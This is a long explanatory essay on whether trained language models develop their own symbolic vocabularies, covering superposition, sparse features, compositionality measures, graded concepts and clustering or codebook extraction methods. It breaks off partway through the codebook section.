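# Symbolic vocabularies that emerge in trained language models, and whether they can be read without human labels

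## What it would mean for a language model to have its own vocabulary

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its makers supply text but no list of concepts, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until the predictions improve. Yet researchers who examine the trained network find internal quantities that rise when a text concerns one recognisable subject and stay near zero otherwise. Automatic methods can extract thousands of these quantities from a single model, and the resulting list resembles the entries of a dictionary.

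An English word keeps roughly the same meaning across sentences, and grammar fixes how it combines with other words. A unit inside a model would likewise be a symbol if it were discrete, reusable, the same in every context, and able to combine with others by rule. The units researchers extract may not have these properties, so more neutral terms are useful. An item is one discrete unit that an extraction method returns, before anyone has judged whether it is a concept. A model's vocabulary is the set of all items a method extracts from it. A concept is a category or property that the model's computation distinguishes and uses, whether or not people have a word for it.

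In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on neural network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define concepts similarly, as reusable units of information that can be identified across contexts. "A dog" and "words of praise" qualify, but a unit with no natural description might too. They note that most research so far has looked at concepts people readily understand.

### Tokens, layers and activations

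Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. Engineers also call this list a vocabulary, but they set it before training, and it is different from the vocabulary just defined. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so the vector for "bank" can reflect that "river" came earlier. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network, then transforms the vector at each position separately.

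Both parts add their results to a running sum, the residual stream. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, slightly simplified:

rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

Here rᵢ is the vector for one token after layer i, aᵢ is what attention adds, and mᵢ is what the MLP adds. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

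An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer. A ten-token sentence in a thirty-layer model produces three hundred activations, each typically thousands of numbers long. Every extraction method takes these activations as its input.

### Why a single neuron rarely stands for one concept

A neuron is one coordinate of the wide intermediate vector inside an MLP. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) defines a neuron as firing on an input when its value on that input is positive. The MLP applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, which gives some reason to hope that individual neurons carry meaning. The residual stream has no such step. One could rotate all its coordinates and adjust the neighbouring weights to match without changing the model's behaviour, so its axes have no special status.

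The simplest vocabulary would have one neuron per concept, but trained networks mostly do not work that way. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a finding by Dreyer and colleagues that in ResNet50, an image classifier, neuron 1929 responded strongly to lipstick and to wild boars, and neuron 1506 to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by a team at the AI company Anthropic, neurons that match a single clear property of the input seem to be rare in large language models.

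The same work gives the standard explanation, superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting concepts share dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours stored in two dimensions. Red is (1, 0), green is (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is (−0.5, −0.87), three arrows spaced at equal angles. The test for a colour takes the dot product of the stored vector and that colour's arrow, and counts a negative result as zero. When only red is stored, the test for red gives 1, while the tests for green and blue give −0.5, which counts as zero. When red and green are both stored, the vector is the sum of their arrows, and the test for each gives 0.5. When all three are stored, the arrows cancel and every test gives zero.

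The scheme therefore works when few of the stored concepts occur at once, which is usually true of text because a sentence involves very little of what a model can represent. It also produces polysemantic neurons. In the colour example, the first coordinate is nonzero for every colour, so on its own it doesn't stand for any single thing. The Anthropic team trained small networks with two dimensions on artificial data with five properties, and varied how rarely the properties occurred. They found that the networks store extra properties in superposition when those properties are sparse. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of storable concepts can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if later layers can read them only by linear operations.

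Some recent results make individual neurons look like better candidates for a model's vocabulary. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined neurons that standard scores flag as polysemantic. Among inputs containing words with several senses, about 57% of the pairs that activated a flagged neuron shared a word form, so part of the apparent polysemanticity comes from counting one ambiguous word as different concepts. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, makes verbs agree with their subjects. When they kept about 200 MLP neurons active and replaced the others with their average values, the model's preference for the correct verb barely changed. Directions from a sparse autoencoder (a small network trained to rebuild activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary) did no better for the same number of units. Still, the experiment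 measures how few neurons a task needs, and a neuron among those 200 may have a quite different function on other texts.

### Concepts as directions

If concepts do not correspond to individual neurons, each may instead correspond to a direction, a fixed pattern across all the coordinates of an activation. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a model encodes concepts as directions in activation space and represents an input as their sum. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes this sum as h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where h is the activation and each c is the vector of one concept present in the input.

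*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two numbers per vector. If the vector for *dogs* is [2.0, −0.3] and the vector for *jump* is [0.6, 1.8], the representation of *dogs jump* is their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. Many methods also multiply each vector by a strength, so that a text can be represented as slightly or mainly about dogs.

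It is hard to work backwards from the sum to the vectors that produced it, because many combinations from a long list of candidates would give [2.6, 1.5]. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, compare the directions to words in a dictionary. They distinguish the size of the dictionary, which may be enormous, from the number of words needed to describe any one input, which should be small. A headline about Djokovic overwhelming Nadal to win Wimbledon might need words for tennis, the two names, a championship match, England, a decisive victory and not much more. If descriptions are always that short and the directions are distinct enough, compressed sensing can recover the words from the sum, even though the dictionary has far more entries than the activation has dimensions.

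None of this establishes that models work this way. The idea became popular through word vectors, in which *king* minus *queen* came out close to *man* minus *woman*, but such regularities depend heavily on which examples are tested. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, reportedly solved 75% of analogies on an early test but under 30% on a larger one. They also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept is a direction, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version already faces counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which models arrange in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always say that a failed case is not one of the concepts it covers. Lee and colleagues want researchers to state the claim for a particular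 model, layer, concept and set of texts, and test it there.

### The dispute between symbols and networks

A plain sum of word vectors also loses word order. McCoy and colleagues give the example of *cats chase dogs*, which gets the same representation as *dogs chase cats* because the three vectors add up to the same total in any order. A system of symbols distinguishes the two sentences because its rules assign each word a position.

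Symbolic theories of mind hold that simple concepts combine into complex thoughts by a kind of syntax, roughly as words combine into sentences. The best-known statement of this view is the philosopher Jerry Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975). In the 1980s, connectionists proposed a rival theory based on neural networks, in which a mental state is a vector of numbers and learning changes the weights between units. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn replied that a theory of mind has to explain why people who can think that cats chase dogs can also think that dogs chase cats, a property called systematicity. If a network explains this with symbols that recombine, they argued, it is merely one way of building a language of thought, and if it has no such symbols, it is false as a theory of the mind. Some connectionists responded that systematicity is not a law of thought.

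Language models have made the argument partly empirical. They handle grammar, logic and computer code, the areas where symbolic theories are strongest, yet every intermediate state is a continuous vector. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the vectors implicitly contain symbolic structure, with each element bound to the position it occupies. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*, argues that the opposition was always too sharp, because language and neural networks each have both symbolic and continuous properties. "A student are" is wrong, but speakers accept both "is" and "are" after "a group of students", and no rule settles when to write "swift" instead of "fast". In a network, a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 gives graded values in the middle and nearly all-or-nothing values at the extremes.

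Bau and colleagues found that changing a single neuron in an older translation network's representation of "supported" turned the French output from past tense ("a appuyé") to present ("appuie"). The neuron has a discrete effect that people can describe, which meets part of the definition of a symbol. Symbols must also combine according to rules, which is harder to establish, and one neuron that changes tense is not enough evidence of that.

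### Where people enter

To claim that a model has its own vocabulary, a researcher must also rule out having supplied it. People can influence the result when they choose which concepts to look for, fit the extraction method, name what the method finds, or judge whether the names are right.

A supervised probe depends on human labels at every stage. The probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that learns to predict a chosen property from a model's activations. To build one for grammatical number, a researcher collects sentences, marks each subject as singular or plural, records the model's activations, and fits weights that separate the two groups. The researcher has already named the property by choosing it, and judges the probe by its accuracy on further sentences marked the same way. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model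 uses it. To test that, the researcher has to alter the activations and see whether the output changes to match.

An example that Lee and colleagues take from Nanda and colleagues shows how much the initial choice of description matters. Nanda and colleagues studied a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes that looked for black and white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes that looked for the pieces of the player to move and those of the opponent reached 99% at the network's fourth layer. A researcher who had tried only black and white might have concluded that the network held no linear map of the board. The problem was the description people chose, not hand annotation, since the rules of Othello determine the board after any sequence of moves.

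A sparse autoencoder is trained only on activations, without labels. It learns directions that rebuild the activations accurately while using few directions at a time, so nobody has to decide in advance that tense or tennis should be among the results. People still decide which model, layer and texts to use, how many directions to learn, and how many may describe one activation. Peng and colleagues stress that their theoretical guarantee depends on choosing that last number appropriately. These decisions can shape the vocabulary, but they do not specify what any item means.

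The result is a numbered list. To label item 4,071, someone has to look at the texts on which it is most active and say what they have in common. A language model can do this instead, an approach called automated interpretation. In *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), several language-model agents split a neuron's activity into groups with related meanings, describe each group, and revise the descriptions according to how well they match the neuron's behaviour. No person writes the labels, but the agents' words come from text that people wrote, so a concept without a human word is harder for them to label.

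*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) studied an image network and scored how much the groups of pictures that activate a neuron differ in meaning. It computed the score for 200 neurons with two text encoders, the parts of image-and-text models that turn words into vectors, and concluded that how distinct two concepts appear depends on the categories of the model evaluating them.

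A method can depend on human labels at one stage and not at another, so describing it as working "without human labels" is not very informative unless the description specifies the stage. A sparse autoencoder with automated interpretation needs no labels for choosing or fitting, but relies on human language for the rest. By contrast, Arora and colleagues fit no dictionary in their neuron experiments, since the neurons are already part of the model, but they chose the contrast between "The parents are" and "The parent is", which determines which neurons count.

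Researchers defend four views of what a model's vocabulary is. One is that it is a list of items. Another is that its symbols are fillers bound to roles, meaning elements tied to positions in a structure. A third is that the underlying structure is continuous rather than discrete, and a fourth is that some of a model's concepts may have no human word. Researchers also disagree over whether the evidence shows that the items belong to the model rather than to the extraction method, that they combine predictably, and that their labels are right.

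## When a set of concepts counts as compositional, and whether it can also be graded

Whether a model's items combine predictably depends on the standard used, and the usual one comes from the study of language. Under the principle of compositionality, the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts determine the meaning of the whole. Most current work on meaning assumes this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004). In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's example, "the kitten sleeps quietly", the meanings of "the" and "kitten" combine to give the subject's meaning, the meanings of "sleeps" and "quietly" combine to give the predicate's, and these two combine to give the sentence's. Szabó (2008), in *The Case for Compositionality*, notes that people always read the principle with a tacit "that's all", meaning that nothing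 except the parts and their arrangement may affect the result.

Taken literally, the principle rules out very little. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* that any function from parts to wholes satisfies it, even one that simply lists a meaning for every sentence. Even an idiom like "He kicked the bucket" would therefore count as compositional. The principle also makes compositionality all or nothing, although English is mostly compositional with exceptions. And it assumes that the parts are already known, but researchers studying a vector inside a network are usually still trying to identify them.

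### Productivity and systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, proposed more demanding tests. The first is productivity, the capacity to form an unlimited number of thoughts or sentences from finite means. A finite system can do this only if it builds most of its representations out of others. Connectionists doubted that people have such a capacity, since hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed this to limited memory, and noted that people easily follow other sentences with nested clauses, such as one about a dog that chased a cat that ate a rat. But people produce only finitely many sentences, so the claim of unlimited capacity rests on an idealisation that an opponent can reject. The same problem arises with a language model, because its size is fixed and researchers can test it on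 only finitely many inputs.

Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore put more weight on systematicity, which needs no such idealisation. They compared native speakers with someone who learns a language by memorising an enormous phrase book. That person could learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like this. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that this is because "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" contain the same parts, and "John" and "the girl" belong to the same grammatical type, so either can fill either position.

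Systematicity is a property of syntax, not of word lists. A learner can know "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer", so a long list of items extracted from a model is not evidence of systematicity, however recognisable the items are. The evidence has to come from what happens when the same items appear in new arrangements.

The shared parts must also contribute approximately the same meaning wherever they appear. "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" are related in meaning only because each word contributes approximately the same thing to both. The same assumption explains why a brown cow is brown and is a cow, and why a red square is red and is a square. Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist, denied that these contributions are constant. He expected that comparing "can with coffee" and "can without coffee" would give a different representation of coffee from comparing "tree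 with coffee" and "tree without coffee", and proposed that the different representations merely resemble one another.

Fodor and Pylyshyn replied with an inference: turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. If "slower than" stands for slightly different relations in the two premises, it is hard to see why the conclusion follows. This is a good argument about what a representation has to do, but it doesn't require identical vectors. A network whose vectors for "slower than" vary from sentence to sentence could still draw the inference if its later layers treat all the variants alike. A test for a constant contribution therefore has to examine an item's effects as well as the direction of its vector.

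### Parts present in the whole and parts recoverable from it

Fodor and Pylyshyn held that in a classical symbol system, the representation of "A and B" contains the representation of "A" as a physical part, just as a written sentence contains its words. Van Gelder (1989), in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, called this concatenative compositionality and argued that it is only one kind. Another kind, functional compositionality, requires only general and reliable procedures for building the whole from its parts and for recovering the parts from the whole. The whole need not contain them.

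His illustration uses Gödel numbers, a way of coding logical formulas as integers. Give the symbol for "not" the number 3 and the letter P the number 5. To code "not P", raise the first two primes to those powers and multiply:

2³ × 3⁵ = 8 × 243 = 1944

Factoring 1944 into 2³ × 3⁵ gives the exponents 3 and 5 in order, which recovers the formula the number encodes, even though neither digit appears in the written numeral. Van Gelder found the same property in a small neural network by Jordan Pollack, which stored a sequence as a pattern of activity over its hidden units. The network could reproduce the elements in the right order, although nothing in the pattern looked like any of them.

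The sum of vectors from the previous section is like a Gödel number, because neither [2.0, −0.3] for *dogs* nor [0.6, 1.8] for *jump* is visible in their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. A sum is functionally compositional only if some procedure can reliably recover the vectors that were added, which is plausible when few vectors from the list are present at once.

The distinction makes it easier for a network to qualify as compositional, but it also gives researchers more to prove. Classical theorists explain behaviour by the physical effects of symbols present in the system. Van Gelder acknowledged that anyone who drops the requirement that parts be present needs another account of how the processing works. A researcher who recovers "dogs" from an activation may have found a part that the network never uses. Researchers can check this in a trained model by replacing the recovered part with another, such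 as the one for "cats", and seeing whether the output changes as it would if the text had mentioned cats.

### Measuring how compositional a set of vectors is

Several researchers have tried to replace a yes-or-no verdict with a number. Four objects are enough to show how their measures behave. Suppose that a model represents coloured shapes by two numbers each, and compare two invented sets of vectors that differ only in the blue square:

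| Object | First set | Second set | Best additive fit to the second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Red square | (2, 3) | (2, 3) | (2, 4) |
| Blue circle | (5, 1) | (5, 1) | (5, 2) |
| Blue square | (5, 3) | (5, 7) | (5, 6) |

The first set is perfectly additive. If red is (2, 0), blue is (5, 0), circle is (0, 1) and square is (0, 3), each object is the sum of its colour and its shape. No such vectors exist for the second set. The last column gives the best least-squares fit using colour and shape vectors, which is off by exactly 1 for every object.

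The reason is that red circle plus blue square and red square plus blue circle each contain every colour and shape once, so under addition the two totals must be equal. In the second set, the second coordinates of these totals are 8 and 4. Additive predictions cannot reproduce this gap of 4, so least squares spreads the error evenly across the four predictions.

**Topographic similarity**, an older measure, is the correlation, across all pairs of inputs, between the distance separating their descriptions and the distance separating their vectors. If the distance between descriptions is the number of attributes that differ, the first set of coloured shapes scores 0.79 and the second 0.33. The second set should score lower, but 0.79 is strangely low for the first, which is exactly additive. The score is below 1 partly because changing the colour moves the vector by 3 and changing the shape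 moves it by 2, while the description counts each as one difference.

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, gives another example of a system whose representations are perfectly predictable from the parts but whose distances do not match. The system represents arithmetic expressions by their results, so 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 get the same vector although the expressions differ. Elmoznino and colleagues, who call this distance-based measure topological similarity, computed it on artificial representations and got the highest value for a one-word vocabulary, which can't express anything.

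**Tree reconstruction error.** Andreas proposed measuring the fit directly. Someone first supplies a breakdown of every input into parts, which he calls a derivation, and chooses an operation for combining vectors, such as addition. An algorithm then searches for the vectors that, when assigned to the parts and combined, come closest to what the model actually produces. The measure is the average distance that remains:

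TRE(X) = (1/n) Σᵢ δ(f(xᵢ), f̂(dᵢ))

Here X is the set of n inputs, f(xᵢ) is the model's vector for input i, dᵢ is the supplied breakdown of that input into parts, f̂(dᵢ) is the vector rebuilt from those parts, and δ is a distance. For a single part, f̂ is the vector the search found. For a combination of a and b, it is f̂(a) ∗ f̂(b), where ∗ is the chosen operation. The error is zero exactly when combining the parts reproduces every vector.

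With addition and ordinary distance, the average error is 0 for the first set of coloured shapes and 1 for the second. The average doesn't show which objects are fitted badly, since a different fit to the second set reproduces three objects exactly and misses the blue square by 4, and its average is also 1.

An error of 1 is also hard to interpret on its own, since multiplying every coordinate by ten would turn it into 10. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) corrects for this by dividing the error by the error for randomly assigned attributes. For example, swapping the labels "red square" and "blue square" in the second set raises the error to 1.8, so the error with the correct labels is a little over half the error with these wrong ones.

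The choice of operation matters even more. Andreas proves that if every input has its own breakdown and the operation is unrestricted, the error can always be zero, because the operation can list the answers. The original principle has the same loophole. Low error is therefore informative only to the extent that the operation is simple.

Andreas tested the measure on vectors for two-word phrases, trained on newspaper text. With addition as the operation, "application form", "polo shirt" and "research project" had the lowest errors, and "fine line", "lip service" and "nest egg" had the highest. That ordering looks right, but across a set of noun compounds the errors had a modest correlation of −0.34 with people's ratings of compositionality. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) applies the approach to phrases in language models. It uses the model's own vectors for the two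 parts instead of searching for them, and relies on annotated syntax trees to decide where to divide the phrase.

In a second experiment, Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks, a speaker and a listener, to communicate about objects with two attributes each. Pairs whose messages had a lower reconstruction error showed a smaller drop in performance on new objects, with a correlation of 0.50. But they also performed worse overall, often because the speaker had settled on a trivial strategy such as sending the same message every time. This is a weakness of the measure, since a constant message gets a low error by being very easy to rebuild from parts, even though it conveys nothing.

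**Complexity-based compositionality.** The definition by Elmoznino and colleagues counts such a case as uncompositional. It relies on Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x), which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs x. Let Z be a table of a model's activations for many inputs. One way to write a short program for Z is to describe each activation by a "sentence" in an invented code, supply a rule that turns sentences into vectors, and then correct whatever errors are left. If W is the set of sentences, p the probabilities with which they occur, and f the rule, then the compositionality of Z is

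C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z | W) = [K(p) + K(W | p) + K(f) + K(Z | W, f)] / [K(f) + K(Z | W, f)]

The numerator is the length of the whole description, which grows with how much the representation can express. The denominator is the length of the rule and the corrections alone, without the code or its sentences. To score high, a representation must express a lot and still follow from its parts by a short rule. With invented lengths of 50 bits for p, 750 for W, 150 for f and 50 for the corrections, the score is 1000/200, or 5. If the rule were a lookup table of 3,950 bits, the score would be 4800/4000, or 1.2, close to the minimum of 1.

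Lookup tables do badly because they grow so quickly. With ten words and sentences of four words, a table that lists every sentence needs 10,000 entries, whereas a rule that gives each word a vector and joins the vectors needs ten. A constant representation also does badly, because its whole description is short to begin with.

These measures differ in what a person has to supply. Topographic similarity needs descriptions of the inputs, and tree reconstruction error needs the correct breakdown of each input, as the survey *Emergent Language* (2024) also notes. C(Z) needs neither, because its sentences are whichever ones give the shortest program. It is the only one of these measures that could in principle find compositional structure no one had thought to describe.

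No algorithm can compute C(Z) exactly. Elmoznino and colleagues calculated it only for artificial data generated by a program they had written, so they knew the length of each component. For other data, they suggest estimating it by training a network to compress activations into discrete codes, but warn that the result may depend on the network's design and training.

For real data they used a version in which the sentences are given. In one experiment, pairs of networks developed a code for talking about objects. Ordinary training gave a score of 1, meaning that the relation between messages and objects was arbitrary. The score was higher when the experimenters periodically reset the networks and taught them the previous generation's code. In another experiment, they compared English image captions with machine translations into French, Spanish, German and Japanese. The scores were roughly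 equal, but this result depends on the assumption that all five languages are equally expressive. Topographic similarity on the same captions was near zero for most of the languages and −0.2 for Japanese. These results are encouraging for the definition but inconclusive about language models, because the version that needs no supplied sentences has not been tested on them.

### What "graded" means

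A smoothly varying representation scores low on C(Z) because a finite set of symbols can only approximate it by rounding, and correcting the rounding errors increases the denominator. Elmoznino and colleagues say that a similar definition with continuous parts may be possible, but they consider only discrete ones. Being compositional and being graded therefore seem to conflict, but whether they do depends on what varies by degree, because people use "graded" for at least three different things.

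Degree of membership, confidence and intensity are different things. A footstool is a borderline piece of furniture, and learning more about it does not settle whether it belongs in the category. Confidence can change with more information. An observer who is 60% sure that a shape in the fog is a dog rather than a bush does not think it is 60% dog, and walking closer will push the figure towards 0 or 100. Intensity can vary even when membership is full and certain. A drizzle and a downpour are both certainly and fully rain, but there is more rain in a downpour.

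These quantities also combine differently. Someone who is 60% confident that an animal is a dog and 50% confident that it is brown should be 30% confident that it is a brown dog, if the two questions are independent. Intensities don't multiply in this way, since a song that is very loud and slightly sad has each property at its own strength. When an item in a language model is active at a strength of 0.6, the number could reflect any of these quantities. To find out which, a researcher could add evidence to the text. This should change a measure of confidence but leave a measure of intensity roughly the same.

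Psychologists have mostly studied something close to degree of membership. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate how well various things exemplified a category, and found wide agreement, for instance that robins are very good examples of birds and penguins are poor ones. People are also quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird than that a less typical bird is one. Rosch and Carolyn Mervis found that the best examples of a category share the most attributes with its other members. Such results inspired prototype theory, which holds that a concept is a summary of typical features, and that a thing falls under the concept if it resembles the summary closely enough.

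Typicality differs from membership, though. A penguin is an atypical bird but fully a bird. In *What Some Concepts Might Not Be* (1983), Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, even though being odd does not come in degrees. Graded ratings alone therefore don't show that a concept has graded membership.

### Why graded concepts seem not to compose

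If membership in a concept comes in degrees, there should be a rule for the degree of membership in a combined concept. The standard proposal came from Lotfi Zadeh's theory of fuzzy sets, in which a thing belongs to a set to some degree between 0 and 1. Its degree of membership in "A and B" is the smaller of its degrees for A and for B.

Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith (1981), in *On the Adequacy of Prototype Theory as a Theory of Concepts*, argued that this minimum rule fails. A guppy is not a typical pet or a typical fish, but it is a very typical pet fish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a guppy scores 0.3 as a pet, 0.5 as a fish and 0.9 as a pet fish. The minimum rule gives 0.3 for pet fish. Other obvious rules also fall well short of 0.9, since multiplying gives 0.15 and averaging gives 0.4. The minimum rule also gives the wrong result for contradictions. Something that is an apple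 to degree 0.5 is also a non-apple to degree 0.5, so the rule makes it "an apple that is not an apple" to degree 0.5, when the right answer is surely 0.

In *The Red Herring and the Pet Fish*, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore (1996) used this example in a wider argument that concepts cannot be prototypes. They argued that concepts must compose, because thought is productive and systematic, and that prototypes do not. The typical pet is something like a dog and the typical fish something like a trout, but no one can infer from this that the typical pet fish is something like a goldfish. People learn that from experience with pet fish. A person can understand "pet fish" from "pet" and "fish" without knowing which kinds people usually keep.

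The argument is strong against the view that a concept is its prototype, but much weaker against the more modest view that a concept has graded structure in addition to whatever makes it compose. Two earlier lines of work had already suggested how grading and composition might fit together.

In *Prototype Theory and Compositionality*, Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee (1995) separated typicality from membership. A vague concept allows many ways of drawing a sharp boundary, and a thing's degree of membership is the share of acceptable boundaries that include it. Half of them include the borderline apple, so it is an apple to degree 0.5. No boundary puts it both inside and outside, so its degree as "an apple that is not an apple" is 0, as it should be. The degree for the combination has to be worked out from the full sets of boundaries, because the two separate degrees don't contain enough information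 to determine it.

They also proposed that a noun resets the scale of its adjective. If things of the kind N have degrees of A that range from a lowest value to a highest value, then a thing's degree of A among the Ns is

(its degree of A − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Suppose that fish range from 0 to 0.33 as pets. The rule then rescales the guppy's 0.3 to about 0.9 among fish. Since a guppy is fully a fish, even the minimum rule now gives about 0.9 for "pet fish". This repair works, but it uses knowledge about how fish in general rate as pets. It counts as composition only if that knowledge is part of the concept of a fish. Otherwise, something besides the parts and their arrangement has affected the result, contrary to Szabó's "that's all".

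James Hampton's experiments from the late 1980s cast doubt on the standard itself. He found that people don't consistently treat combined concepts as logical conjunctions. Some who deny that chess is a sport will accept it as "a sport which is a game". In his account, people merge the attributes of both concepts, keep any that either concept requires, drop any that either excludes, and add others from experience. Part of this process is compositional, but adding attributes from experience is not. A theory that matched the minimum rule exactly would therefore be wrong about human concepts. By the same reasoning, a language model whose representation of "pet fish" differs from the sum of "pet" and "fish" may have learned how people use the phrase.

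### Symbols that hold a blend

*Optimization and Quantization in Gradient Symbol Systems* (Smolensky, Matthew Goldrick and Donald Mathis, 2014) describes structures in which the symbols themselves are graded. Each position, or role, in an ordinary symbolic structure holds exactly one element, its filler, but here a role can hold a weighted blend of fillers. For example, with invented weights, the first consonant of a syllable might be 0.8 of a *k* and 0.2 of a *g*. Optimisation favours structures that satisfy the rules of the grammar, while quantisation simultaneously pushes each role towards a single filler. The paper applies the idea to speech production, where instruments detect continuous variation in sounds that linguists usually describe as discrete. Its simulations suggested that one system could account for both the continuous variation and the discrete categories.

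Blending and composition are compatible here because a blend can be added like any other filler. In the first set of coloured shapes, half red and half blue is (3.5, 0). Adding the vector for a circle, (0, 1), gives (3.5, 1), which is halfway between the red circle and the blue circle. The same colour vector works for squares. A vocabulary can therefore have graded elements and still combine them by a simple rule, despite the low score for continuous representations.

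An additive representation can lose information when the weights stand for confidence. Suppose a model is unsure whether it has read about a red circle or a blue square. Averaging those two vectors in the first set gives (3.5, 2). But averaging the red square and the blue circle also gives (3.5, 2), so the representation no longer shows which colour went with which shape. In the second set, which is not additive, the two averages are (3.5, 4) and (3.5, 2), so the representation still distinguishes the two cases. Some departures from additivity may therefore be useful to a model that has to keep track of which possibilities go together.

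## The view that the vocabulary is a list of items: clusters, codebooks and sparse features

On the simplest view, a model's vocabulary is a list of items that recur across texts. Describing an activation means saying which items are present in it.

The argument for this view starts from the fact that a model has too many possible internal states for anyone to study one by one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) notes that the number of states grows exponentially with the model's size. People can understand them only if they break down into parts that make sense separately. A thousand properties that are each present or absent give about 10³⁰¹ combinations, but someone who learns what the thousand properties mean can describe any combination.

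There is also evidence that such parts exist. Researchers have repeatedly found directions that correspond to recognisable properties, as in the word vectors and the Othello network described earlier. If single directions are meaningful, a basic set of them plausibly generates the rest. Superposition would explain why this set is hard to see in individual neurons, and how it could contain more directions than there are neurons.

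Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic set three conditions for a list of items to be a useful description of a layer. First, people must be able to describe the inputs on which each item is active. Second, they must be able to describe the item's effect on later computation, and the two descriptions must agree. Third, the items together must account for a large part of what the layer does. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of such items.

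Earlier methods describe each activation by a single item, while later ones describe it as a sum of several. The single-item methods are easier to follow.

### Grouping activations into clusters

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, made a list by grouping activations that lie close together in BERT, a Google language model that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. They kept about 210,000 word occurrences from 250,000 news sentences, leaving out grammatical words such as "the", words that occurred only once, and words that occurred more than ten times.

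Their algorithm, hierarchical clustering, starts with every activation in its own group. It then repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the total squared distance between each activation and its group's average. For example, if two single activations are 2 apart, their average is 1 from each, so merging them adds 1² + 1² = 2. Dalvi and colleagues stopped at 1,000 groups, a number they chose to avoid very large and very small groups.

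The algorithm groups individual occurrences of words, so one word can belong to several groups. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024), which reuses the procedure, gives the example of groups that capture different facets of the word "trump".

Three annotators examined 279 of the 1,000 groups from BERT's final layer and judged 243, or 87%, to be meaningful. Many were finer than the categories linguists use. For example, one group contained decimal numbers used as percentages and another contained those used for sums of money, although a standard tagger marks both as numbers. Dalvi and colleagues compared all 1,000 groups with parts of speech and found that only 30% matched a single one, even though a match required just 90% of a group's words to fit.

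Some groups also reflected associations that were not in the sentences. BERT's activation for "housekeeping", in a headline about welfare staff uncovering an error, fell into a group with "Moms", "Granny" and "Nanny". An annotator would be unlikely to look for that group, so finding it is an advantage of clustering over probing.

The 87% figure shows that words in a group usually have something in common, but not that BERT uses the grouping. Human annotators also decided what counted as a concept. If they found no relation among the words, Dalvi and colleagues called the group uninterpretable, but acknowledged that BERT might have learned a relation that people cannot recognise.

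### Learning a codebook

Hierarchical clustering compares every activation with every other, so doubling the number of activations roughly quadruples the memory it needs. Dalvi and colleagues estimated that 200,000 activations would need about 400 gigabytes. A codebook avoids this problem by comparing each activation only with a fixed set of vectors, called codes, and assigning it to the nearest code.

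Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, trained a codebook on the activations of models whose own weights stayed fixed. A small encoder network first turns an activation h into a vector z. The nearest-code rule then picks the code with the smallest squared distance from z:

j* = argminⱼ ‖z − eⱼ‖²

Here eⱼ is code number j. Suppose z is (4, 1) and the codes are (3, 3), (5, 0) and (0, 1). The squared distances are 5, 2 and 16, so the rule picks (5, 0). A second small network, the decoder, then approximates the original activation using only this code.

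Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the following loss:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + β‖z − e‖²

The first term is the error in the reconstructed activation ĥ. The second term, weighted by β, holds the assigned code e fixed and pulls the encoder's output z towards it. Yu and colleagues set β to 0.25. Because the choice of code is not differentiable, the algorithm copies the gradient for e unchanged to z.

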